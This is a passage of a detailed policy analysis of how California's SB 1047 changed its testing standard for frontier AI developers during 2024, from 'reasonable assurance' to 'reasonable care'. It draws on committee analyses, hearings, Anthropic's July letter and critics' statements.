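Even without the exemption, developers would have had to make some guesses about models they had not yet trained. A developer had to judge before training whether an unreasonable risk remained, and its protocol had to provide reasonable assurance about the result. But the developer could base that protocol on safeguards as well as on predictions about the model.

### Why the committee abolished the exemption

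The Assembly privacy committee's staff recommended removing the exemption in their analysis for the hearing on 18 June, and the text printed two days later left it out. The staff gave two reasons. The first, which came from the Chamber, was that asking developers to assess a model "before it exists" was confusing and put them in an impossible position. The staff accepted this objection too readily, since their discussion of it mentions neither the comparison route nor the second decision after training.

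The staff's other reason was that the bill treated models above a certain amount of computing power as inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them completely on the developer's own word. The staff wanted every developer of a covered model to have a governance program and carry out a basic risk assessment.

Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and the exemption arguably corrected for this by excusing large models that turned out to be harmless. The staff wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless," but they preferred to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027. That would have been slower than exempting models one at a time, but it gave the decision to a public body. Abolishing the exemption also meant that a developer could no longer avoid testing a model by predicting that it would be safe.

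The staff found a related loophole in the rules for copies. The determination and most of the duties applied only to original models, and the February definition of a "derivative model" included unmodified copies. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to other hardware and argued that the copy was exempt. The committee's amendments made developers responsible for both original and derivative models.

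The Chamber had complained that developers could not get the exemption, and the committee responded by making it unavailable to everyone. Companies with weaker models lost the most, because the comparison route would have spared them the full assessment.

The committee's text also dropped the rule about known testing weaknesses, since that rule existed only to define an unreasonable exemption. Instead, the text required developers to "consider" applicable guidance from the division, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and other reputable standard-setting organizations. A competitor's discovery that a test was flawed no longer had any stated legal effect. The Attorney General could have held a developer responsible for ignoring such a discovery only by persuading a court that an assurance based on a test with a known flaw was not reasonable.

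## June and July 2024: reasonable assurance, defined as less than certainty

With the exemption gone, every developer of a covered model had to meet the same test. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to CalMatters' transcript. The amended bill required developers to write a protocol before training a covered model. If followed, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It also had to name specific tests and the results that would be sufficient for that assurance.

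The 3 July amendments kept this duty. The law firm Foley (2024) described the same protocol and assurance in a summary of the July text for its clients.

A developer could give the assurance before a model existed, because the assurance concerned the developer's plan. A protocol could require staff to stop training, add safeguards or lock the model away if a test went badly, and people could have confidence in such a plan before they knew what the model would be able to do. This partly answered the Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22," although the developer still had to choose its tests in advance.

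### From a capability to a risk

In June, the requirement for a protocol's tests changed from showing that the model had no hazardous capability to showing that it posed no unreasonable risk. A capability is what a skilled user can get a model to do. Risk also depends on who can access the model, what obstacles they face, and how often they would succeed.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let c be the probability that a model can really help a novice make a pathogen, n the number of serious attempts each year, s the share of those attempts that get past the developer's safeguards, and h the chance that an attempt with the model's help ends in a critical harm. The expected number of critical harms per year is then

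c × n × s × h

Suppose c is 0.5, n is 10 and h is 0.05. A developer that had to rule out the capability would fail, because c is far too high. But if its safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, then s is 0.01 and the expected harm is 0.0025 catastrophes a year, or one in 400 years. People could disagree about whether that risk is unreasonable, and the June text allowed the developer to argue that it is not.

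A company that publishes its model's weights has a much weaker argument. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, notes that determined people could strip the safeguards from open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. For such a model, s is close to 1, and the same example gives one catastrophe every four years.

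Since February, the bill had allowed a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability to rely on safeguards instead. The June text merged the two routes into one. The Assembly committee's staff presented this as a cleanup of terminology, writing that the bill had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms" and had defined the second term by reference to the first. But the edit also changed what a developer's tests had to establish.

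The amended bill also no longer required that a harm be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. Instead, it excluded harms from information that was already publicly accessible. The staff called this solution imperfect. One reason was that information might be online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

### What the tests had to cover

The committee's text set looser testing rules than earlier versions. It dropped the "reasonable margin for safety," so a model no longer failed for coming close to a dangerous threshold. It also no longer required outside experts, so a developer could use its own staff to test the effects of later modifications. It kept the requirement to give enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests.

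The amendments also removed the rule against starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained. They instead required developers to take other reasonable measures to keep their models from posing such risks. This change was sensible because developers have the least evidence about a model before they train it.

The staff's version prohibited developers from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Earlier texts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing it. The staff found in Merriam-Webster that "refrain" can mean holding back from a passing impulse, and worried that a developer might comply just by trying not to release the model.

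The hardest part of the new testing duty concerned derivatives, the versions of a model that other people had altered. A developer's protocol had to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about them. Under the 5 June text, the original developer was responsible for a fine-tuned version unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. The committee replaced this percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. That limit equaled 30 percent of the original training compute for a model that only just qualified as covered, and 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much. For any model trained with more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the change therefore meant that less fine-tuning was needed to end the original developer's responsibility.

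Even so, the committee staff doubted that a developer could give assurance about a model that might later be trained further, by nearly a third of the original amount. "It is not clear that this is possible," they wrote. They proposed letting the Frontier Model Division change the limit by regulation from 2027, but developers would have had to give the assurance until then.

### Less than certainty

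The bill's central phrase, "reasonable assurance," had been in the text since February without a definition. On 5 June, Wiener added a sentence to define it, saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." The same amendment removed "reasonably exclude the possibility." *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi's clause-by-clause review of the amendment, lists the definition as a new paragraph (u). Two weeks later, the committee's markup moved it to paragraph (q) without changing the wording.

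thezvi took the definition as confirmation that the bill used the phrase "as understood in other law." A court might well have read it that way, but other law is more specific. Auditors, for example, have to reach "a high level of assurance." SB 1047 specified only that developers did not have to reach certainty, leaving the minimum to be inferred from the word "reasonable."

The gap matters because the amount of testing depends heavily on the confidence required. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model's success rate on a dangerous task is below p. If it makes n independent attempts and all of them fail, it can have confidence C in that conclusion when

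(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

The table gives the number of attempts needed, every one of which has to fail.

| Confidence | To show a success rate below 1 in 100 | To show a success rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 161 | 16,094 |
| 95% | 299 | 29,956 |
| 99% | 459 | 46,050 |

A developer could not have told from the definition whether 161 attempts would be enough or 46,050 were needed. Perhaps 99 percent already amounts to "practical certainty," in which case the bottom row exceeded what the bill required.

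One way to set the required level of confidence is to demand more where the possible harm is greater. The staff quoted a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, which said that confidence in a powerful system should be "well justified" and should grow with the size of the system's potential effects. The Lake Erie reactor case had depended on a similar idea, but the drafters of SB 1047 did not include it in their definition.

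The definition also did not list what evidence would count. The closest thing to a list was in another part of the bill, which required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions that the Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. The draft had to consider how rigorous the developer's protocol was, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, whether the developer had followed it, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks given the state of the art. These factors were in the bill two months before Wiener changed the wording to "reasonable care." Nearly all of them concern conduct, so jurors who followed them would have judged reasonable assurance much as they judge reasonable care.

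No one had the job of deciding before release whether a developer's assurance was reasonable. The Division would have received the protocols, reviewed the certifications and advised the Attorney General, but developers would not have needed its approval. The state could have sought civil penalties before any harm occurred, so a company could have faced them for weak evidence alone. In August, Wiener narrowed this power at the request of the AI developer Anthropic.

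### Swearing to it

Under the June text, a developer had to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of first releasing a model, and again every year while the model stayed in use. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the annual certificate, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, the outcome of the developer's assessment, and the risk that the protocol would fail even if everyone followed it.

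Certifying compliance included certifying that the protocol provided reasonable assurance. That judgment is harder for an officer to swear to than a fact, such as that the company ran twelve tests on a certain date, and the bill contained little guidance on how to make it.

The criminal risk was still narrow. As Brookings explains, a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating something they know to be false, so an officer who was too optimistic about the company's tests would not have committed a crime. The officer would have had more reason to hesitate after reading a memo from the company's own scientists saying that the tests were too weak to support any conclusion.

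The certificate also had to describe how the officer had checked compliance, including the materials they reviewed and the tests they relied on, which made it harder to sign without examining the evidence. The oath encouraged companies to settle internal doubts before release, but it also encouraged them to keep those doubts out of writing, though the bill's whistleblower protections discouraged this.

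Brookings adds that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. Some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor would threaten perjury charges anyway. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August.

The committee also planned for outside auditors. Earlier versions of the bill had an optional scheme for accrediting them, but the June text would have required developers, from 1 January 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. No earlier version had given anyone outside the company a say before release.

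Checking that a company ran the tests in its protocol and got the results it reported is ordinary audit work. But the bill also required the tests to be sufficient for reasonable assurance, and auditors had no accepted standard for judging that. Depending on how strict they were, auditors might have refused nearly every company or accepted any protocol that the company followed. The Division could have narrowed this range through its guidance and accreditation rules, which might eventually have settled what "reasonable assurance" meant.

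### "Every possible use"

The bill's opponents objected to something much stronger than the text required. The Chamber of Commerce told the committee in June that a developer "could not foresee, let alone block, any and all conceivable uses" of its model, and that liability should fall on the user who intended harm. Others developed the point over the summer, and Brookings collects their statements:

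- Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) wrote in an open letter that the degree of confidence they thought the bill required was "virtually impossible" to reach.
- Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs" by making them "predict every possible use of their model."
- Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."
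- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, said the bill applied to people who fine-tune models, "regardless of training costs."

In a letter responding to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener wrote that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about how a model would perform were not perjury.

A Brookings commentary argues that the critics had misread the bill. When the Caltech researchers published their letter, the bill already required only reasonable assurance, which it defined as less than certainty. According to the commentary, such misreadings probably helped get the standard removed.

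The commentary is right about certainty. The critics also left out two other limits. The assurance covered only critical harms, so the bill did not require a developer to predict who would use its model to write spam or cheat in an exam. It also covered only unreasonable risks of those harms, so a developer could acknowledge that a misuse was possible and still comply. It is hard for a company to consider the main ways its model might help somebody build a weapon, but the task is finite.

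The bill's $100 million threshold excluded most of the coders and entrepreneurs Li referred to. The largest training run that Foley knew of in the summer of 2024, for Google's Gemini Ultra, had used an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, half the bill's computing threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz had a better case than Brookings allows when it attributes the firm's claim to a misreading of the word "developer." The June text set the fine-tuning threshold in operations, with no dollar figure. At the prices of the time, 3 × 10^25 operations cost roughly $30 million, which few startups could spend on fine-tuning, but that cost would have fallen as computing got cheaper. Wiener added a $10 million minimum in August, which would have been unnecessary if the threshold had already depended on cost.

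Brookings partly concedes another of Li's complaints, that the bill would kill open models by requiring developers to be able to shut them down. The June amendments limited the requirement to copies the developer controlled, but another line of the bill still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener corrected the line in August.

The idea, raised by critics, that developers should have to prove their products safe also appeared in the committee's official analysis. Staff quoted principles from TechEquity, an advocacy group, under which developers bear the burden of demonstrating "that their tools do not create harm." SB 1047 never included that rule, but a reader of the analysis could understandably have thought that some of the bill's supporters wanted it to.

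### How much testing is enough

Even a developer that understood that "reasonable assurance" did not require certainty could not find out how much testing it did require. This is a better objection to the standard than the one based on misreading the term.

The bill's defenders conceded much of this. Brookings accepts that the abilities of the most advanced language models are "quite difficult to fully elicit" and that the industry's best practices for doing so were "still developing." Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in August, acknowledged that testing can be iterative and that developers might not be able to specify their tests before training. The June text had required them to specify both the tests and the passing results in advance.

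The committee had also weakened the bill's best means of filling the gap. The 5 June text required developers without the exemption to implement all "covered guidance." This included guidance from the Division and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as well as industry best practices such as the testing procedures of developers with comparable models. If the leading companies had settled on a good test for biological weapons risks, the others would have had to use it. From 20 June, the bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance. The Division still had to issue standards, but the bill set no deadline.

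The staff had defended the bill as close to what developers already claimed to do. If those existing procedures were enough for reasonable assurance, the phrase did little more than make the companies' own choices enforceable. Otherwise, the bill demanded more than the staff suggested, and nobody could say how much more.

Supporters fairly replied that legislatures often enact standards they cannot quantify, and that reactor regulators had worked with "reasonable assurance" for decades. But a reactor company got the commission's decision before it switched the reactor on, while a developer under SB 1047 might have had to wait for a lawsuit to learn whether its evidence was good enough.

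A stricter reply is that if the best available tests cannot justify confidence that a model will not help to kill thousands of people, the developer should not release it, and a law that stops the release is working as intended. This is probably the strongest reason to prefer an assurance standard. But it is hard to reconcile with the staff's statement to the committee that the bill would prohibit release "only in extreme cases." If the tests were as immature as both sides said, such uncertainty might have been normal for the most capable models.

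Developers could address this problem with safeguards, which is where the move from capability to risk mattered most. A developer that could not measure its model's capabilities could assume the worst and base its case on who had access, what its filters blocked, and how quickly it could detect misuse and cut off the user. Such evidence has gaps too, because a filter that stops every known trick may fail against a new one. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers can see some of those failures and correct them. For that developer, the missing standard meant expense and legal risk, but compliance was still possible.

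A developer planning to publish its model's weights could not rely on most of those safeguards. The June text also required reasonable assurance about versions modified by others, so the developer had to show, largely from tests of the original model, that strangers with time and computing power would not make it dangerous. The developer might have managed this for a model plainly too weak to help with a critical harm. For a model near the threshold, the whole case would have rested on capability tests, and nobody could tell the developer how many tests were enough.

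## Who asked for the change, and the reasons given

On 23 July 2024, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Her committee was the last to consider the bill before it went to the Assembly floor. Anthropic (2024) opposed the bill as written but promised its support if Wiener made every change it proposed.

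Hank Dempsey, who signed the letter, accepted much of the case for a law. He wrote that AI models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. He complained little about cost. Anthropic had already applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million on training. The company wanted to keep what it called the bill's "safety core": developers would have safety plans, the public would know how the plans worked, and developers would have a reason to make them effective.

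### Who should judge a safety plan, and when

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement." Under the July text, the state could sue a developer for large penalties over an inadequate protocol, even if nobody had been hurt. Its letter quoted "reasonable assurance" once, as an example of a standard the state could enforce this way.

Dempsey wrote that such enforcement might suit a mature industry, but that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research." He cited Anthropic's own safety policy, which was less than a year old and the first in the industry. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it, but applying it to a product for the first time still exposed many ambiguities. State officials had never built a frontier model, so Anthropic saw a substantial risk that they would be wrong about what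 prevents a catastrophe.

This is useful evidence about the state of testing, although it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. If the company with the oldest policy found gaps only when it used the policy, other developers probably had gaps they hadn't noticed, and an outside reviewer might have found some of them before a release. Anthropic did not draw this conclusion itself.

The complaint about prescriptive rules had also weakened by July, because developers now only had to "consider" official guidance. The remaining concern was that the Attorney General might later judge a developer's tests insufficient.

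Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

1. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
3. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm.

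Suppose a developer tests its model for help with biological weapons only by asking it questions, while its competitors also test versions that experts have fine-tuned. Under the July text, the state could have argued before release that the tests were too weak to give reasonable assurance. Under Anthropic's plan, the state would have had no case if the developer described its tests honestly and ran them. If a terrorist later fine-tuned the model and used it in an attack, the missing test would have counted against the developer.

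On that last point, Anthropic wanted more than California negligence law clearly provided, given the state's usual rule on harm done by third parties. Dempsey conceded that courts would rightly excuse a laptop maker whose computer a terrorist had used to plan an attack, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But AI developers can in principle train a model to refuse. Anthropic therefore thought developers owed a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them, and should share liability even when someone else had partly caused the catastrophe.

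### How well liability deters

Anthropic argued that a threat of liability would make use of what developers know about their own models and leave them free to change methods as they learned. But its force depends on what a developer believes and how much it can pay. A developer that cares only about its own losses will run a safety test if the cost is less than

p × q × min(L, A)

where p is the developer's own estimate of the chance that the test would avert a catastrophe, q is the chance that a court would hold it liable for the catastrophe, L is the loss and A is the most it could pay.

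Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a $50 billion catastrophe. The test prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. But if the developer could pay at most $10 billion and has an even chance of escaping liability, the test saves the developer only $500,000 in expected payments, and the developer will skip it. A developer that thinks that chance of averting a catastrophe is zero won't pay for any test.

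Anthropic presented that last feature as an advantage. It wrote that honest skeptics could decline to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril." But if a skeptic were mistaken, the people harmed by its model would share that peril, and compensation cannot undo mass casualties. This is the main argument for enforcing a standard before release, even an imperfect one.

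The plan also depended on best practices that Anthropic itself said did not yet exist. The company expected them to emerge as developers published and revised their protocols. If a catastrophe had happened before then, jurors would have had little to compare a developer's protocol with. They could still have found the whole industry careless, as Judge Hand did with the tug owners in *The T. J. Hooper*, but that case would have been harder to win.

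### Whether Anthropic asked for "reasonable care"

Anthropic used the words "reasonable care" in proposing one clause that would make the quality of a protocol a factor in deciding whether a developer had exercised such care before a catastrophe. It also described the bill as mostly a way of "strengthening and clarifying existing tort law," and protocols as a record of what companies believed was a reasonable standard of care.

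In its letter, Anthropic asked Wiener for a structure in which reasonable care mattered after a catastrophe. Before one, a company's protocol would have had no standard to meet, because the company would have decided what went in it. Anthropic did not ask him to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the duty to write a protocol. Wiener applied "reasonable care" to duties that also held before release, which went further than Anthropic had proposed.

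Many of its other requests closely match the August amendments. The right-hand column below follows the overview by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

| Anthropic's request in July | The August amendments |
|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Civil penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk to public safety |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | The protocol's quality and the developer's investigation of risks become factors in judging reasonable care |
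| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished; an existing agency takes over its main tasks |
| Stop requiring precise tests before training starts | Developers record specific tests before release instead |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million minimum |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
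| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors' duties reduced |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | No change listed |
| Remove the duty of cloud providers to check their customers | No change listed |

The request about tests relates most directly to the duty. Dempsey called safety policies "wet clay" and argued that precise rules could lock the industry into poor practices. Because training could take several months, he also thought it impractical for a developer to describe every later test fully and reproducibly before training began. He added that, on one reading, the bill stopped a developer from giving a model to outside testers until somebody had tested it, a different catch-22 from the one the California Chamber of Commerce raised.

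In August, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the company's proposal and the original bill. Press coverage was less exact about who had asked for which changes. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits the company with the changes to enforcement and perjury, and lists the shift to "reasonable care" separately, with other changes.

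### What the other critics wanted

Most of the bill's opponents wanted the state to wait, exempt them or drop the bill, and were not negotiating over the wording of the standard.

The request to wait was partly about testing. In the spring, the coalition of trade associations told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody yet knew what would qualify as an industry best practice. It proposed waiting for the US AI Safety Institute to finish its work, then considering protocols tied to the institute's standards. Those standards would have given developers clearer instructions, but the legislature could not control when, or whether, the institute would produce them.

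At the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 July, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce focused on liability for other people's misuse, comparing the bill to making an engine designer certify that nobody could use the engine to build a dangerous car. CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), also records Wiener's reply that car and aircraft makers have to follow safety procedures when they design an engine, even though a driver or pilot may later misuse it.

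Other requests had little to do with whether models could be tested:

- California Life Sciences, a trade group, sought an exemption for its industry.
- The Chamber of Progress argued that the bill favored large incumbents, because models built on existing ones would get lighter treatment than new ones.
- Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would stifle innovation and let China take the lead, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.
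- Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, said the company worried about innovation, especially in open models. He called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix."

McKinley's remark appears in the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The newspaper also reported that eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and Anna Eshoo, wrote to Newsom on 15 August asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Wiener announced his amendments the same day, so the letter probably did not prompt them. But Lofgren had written to Wiener on 7 August, and Khanna had published a statement on the bill on 13 August.

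The amendments did not satisfy the bill's national business opponents. On 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged a veto, arguing that the bill was premature, duplicated federal work and might be impossible for developers of open models to comply with. Its letter did not mention the new standard. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, who also remained opposed, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance."

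Some supporters wanted Wiener to make the bill stricter instead. The Future of Life Institute told the Senate committee in the spring that developers would find it extremely hard to assess, in early tests, whether a model could cause $500 million of damage. It therefore asked him to remove that figure, so that a model able to help with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would count as dangerous whatever the likely cost. It also wanted independent audits, so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework."

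### The professors' letter

The best-known academic support for the bill came eight days before the August amendments. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) described SB 1047 as the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists who have won the Turing Award, their field's highest honor. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor at Harvard.

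The professors stressed that the bill required no license, relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and did not hold companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. Their letter doesn't mention "reasonable assurance" or defend a strict standard of proof. They argued that catastrophic risks were probable and significant enough "to make safety testing and common-sense precautions necessary," and that some could emerge within years if companies took too little care.

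The professors also compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which companies and governments had made safe through deliberate effort, and cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation. The comparison supports the case for government oversight, but it doesn't settle how much confidence a test of an AI model can provide, because engineers testing an aircraft have a much better idea of how it might fail. The professors said nobody should underestimate the challenge of developing highly capable AI safely. That view is consistent with thinking that tests are necessary but not yet good enough.

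### What legislators asked about testing

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that most developers probably could not make a positive safety determination before training. They did not treat this as a defect, since a developer could still train its model under safeguards. They also reported Wiener's view that nobody could yet specify the appropriate guidance in full detail. The vague definition of guidance was intentional, because the field would keep changing.

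At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what testing for catastrophic dangers involved and how long it took, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). Wiener passed the question to Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. Painter said that METR took no position on legislation.

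He said testers needed fewer than ten weeks with the models of the time to see "early evidence" that a dangerous capability was absent. He put the cost at between hundreds of thousands of dollars and several million, or less than 10 percent of a $100 million training run. He added that there were still many ways to do the tests and that new ones were emerging.

Painter's figures countered the claim that testing was unaffordable. They did not show that a few weeks of testing would justify releasing a model, because early evidence that a model lacks a capability is far from enough to rule it out. Irwin then asked the bill's opponents what would happen if AI development slowed down.

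Other questions at the hearing concerned timing and the economy, not what a test result could prove. Irwin asked what harm waiting until the risks were better known would do, and doubted that the new Frontier Model Division could hire enough technical experts. Josh Hoover asked the opponents for a better balance. Joe Patterson wanted more time to hear from the companies affected, because the committee had rewritten so much of the bill.

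The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state should wait until harm had happened, which she called the current model of law, or try to prevent it. This was closer to the choice Anthropic would pose five weeks later. She favored prevention, partly because many of the companies opposing the bill already carried out risk assessments. "This is not something that is novel," she said.

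Wiener relied on the same argument at both Assembly hearings. On 2 July, he responded to claims that the tests did not exist by saying that all the large laboratories had promised, at the White House and in South Korea, to carry them out. Ash Kalra, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, noted that some companies had committed to even stronger standards.

These promises made it awkward for companies to call testing impossible, but a company can sincerely promise a test that turns out to be weak. The argument was therefore a stronger case for requiring companies to test than for requiring them to reach a given level of confidence.

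Assemblymember Damon Connolly asked the opponents whether the public should have to rely on voluntary commitments when the harms could be catastrophic. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-founded Databricks and other companies, gave the most direct answer. He said the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests, and he proposed funding a research institute to study models and publish credible benchmarks. Public pressure would then lead developers to use the benchmarks, he said, and if they refused, others could run the tests.

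Stoica's proposal would have helped developers and regulators, who both lacked agreed tests. But public pressure is a weak sanction against a company that releases its model despite a bad result. And outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer chooses to share it.

The Assembly privacy committee's staff expressed the plainest official doubt about testing when they questioned whether a developer could answer for a model that others might later retrain heavily. This doubt and the Senate staff's comment on determinations before training were both about predicting a future model. Neither committee's staff concluded that tests of a finished, unaltered model were inadequate.

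### The sponsors' explanation

Calvin's overview gives two reasons for replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care." One is that models can behave in unexpected ways, so nobody could foresee every potential harm. The other is that reasonable care is "the most common standard in existing tort liability." He added that the new phrase clarified the bill's focus on testing and reducing risk.

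The argument that developers cannot foresee everything a model will do does not settle which standard is better. Since June, the bill had stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, so developers did not have to foresee everything. Unexpected behavior is also a reason to demand better evidence before release. Unpredictability supports a duty of care only if developers should not be responsible for dangers that a careful search would have missed. That view is defensible, but it is a choice about who should bear the risk.

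The legal reason is stronger, since jurors already use the standard of reasonable care and, by August, the bill no longer had a specialist regulator to give "reasonable assurance" a settled meaning. The duty was still imprecise, because none of the large body of case law on reasonable care was about testing AI models for catastrophic capabilities. In April, the Senate committee's staff had noted that reasonableness was a common standard in tort law, but warned that using it in so many parts of the bill made the text hard to interpret.

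A separate amendment let developers record their specific tests before release rather than before training. Calvin's reason for it was that testing can be iterative, and Anthropic had made almost the same point in July.

### Weighing the explanations

Industry pressure best explains the timing. The August amendments came about three weeks after Anthropic's letter and granted many of its requests. Wiener said he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Opposition from Democrats in Congress was also growing. KQED reported that the Appropriations Committee passed the bill along party lines, so this opposition was a greater threat than Republican votes.

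People were clearly thinking about whether the bill would pass. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make passage more likely. After her committee's vote, Wicks spoke of finding rules that allow some guardrails without stifling innovation. Neither comment was about the reliability of tests.

Pressure explains the choice of words less well. The trade associations objected to liability, perjury and the new regulator, and Meta thought the bill would be hard to fix. Of these requests, only Anthropic's used the phrase "reasonable care," and Anthropic wanted it for a narrower purpose. If Wiener had given the company exactly what it asked for, developers would have had no standard to meet when writing their protocols.

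A preference for familiar law explains much of that gap, because the bill's supporters had described it in terms of negligence well before Anthropic wrote. On 18 June, Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode Justice, told the Assembly committee that SB 1047 would "clarify the duty of care for developers by building upon existing tort law." Wiener said there that he had rejected strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it acted reasonably. He added that a developer that had done the safety evaluation was protected, and that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophic harm.

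The bill's text at the time did not fully support either statement, since a developer's tests had to be good enough to provide reasonable assurance and the state could seek penalties before any harm occurred. But the statements suggest that Wiener already thought of the bill as a duty to behave responsibly. He may have seen the August amendments less as a retreat than as a correction that brought the text closer to what he had been telling legislators. He had held this view since at least June, though, so it does not explain why he changed the wording only in August.

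Doubt about testing is the least likely cause of the change in wording, although Calvin gave a version of it as a reason. People who shared the doubt wanted very different things: Stoica wanted research, the Future of Life Institute wanted audits, and Anthropic wanted liability after harm occurred. Wiener also told committees throughout June and July that the tests were feasible. The doubt more plausibly explains why developers no longer had to specify their tests before training.

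Anthropic's letter and the wider campaign most likely gave Wiener a reason to reopen the text, and he and the sponsors probably chose a phrase that already fitted their view of the bill. Calvin does not say who proposed the phrase. At the 2 July hearing, Wiener had invited anyone who thought the bill's language on testing was wrong to suggest better wording, and said he was "all ears."

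## August 2024: reasonable care

Wiener announced the change to "reasonable care" on 15 August 2024, and the Legislature printed the new wording four days later. The amendment changed almost every sentence about testing. CalMatters reprints the 19 August version with the deleted words next to the new ones. "Reasonable care" remained in the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

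| Subject | 3 July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the protocol | Reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk | Protections that would fulfill a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing one |
| Tests in the protocol | Specific tests and results, sufficient for reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives pose no unreasonable risk | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate whether they pose one |
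| Detail for repeating the tests | In the protocol, before training | In records of the tests, before use or release |
| Safeguards | "Implement reasonable safeguards" | "Take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" |
| Release ban | Unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will" cause or materially enable one |
| Uses under the ban | Commercial or public | Anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance |
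| Independent audits | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2026 |

### From showing absence to investigating

In July, a developer's protocol had to name tests and results that would give reasonable assurance that a model did not pose an unreasonable risk. In the enrolled text, it had to identify a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate if" the model posed one. The August wording required developers to evaluate the risk carefully, but no longer required their evidence to support the conclusion that it was not unreasonable.

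An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous, show that it is probably safe enough, or be inconclusive. Under the July text, a developer with inconclusive results did not meet the standard, because it lacked the results it needed for assurance. The August text allowed the same developer to meet the testing requirement if a careful company would have stopped testing at that point. The developer still had to put safeguards in place and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

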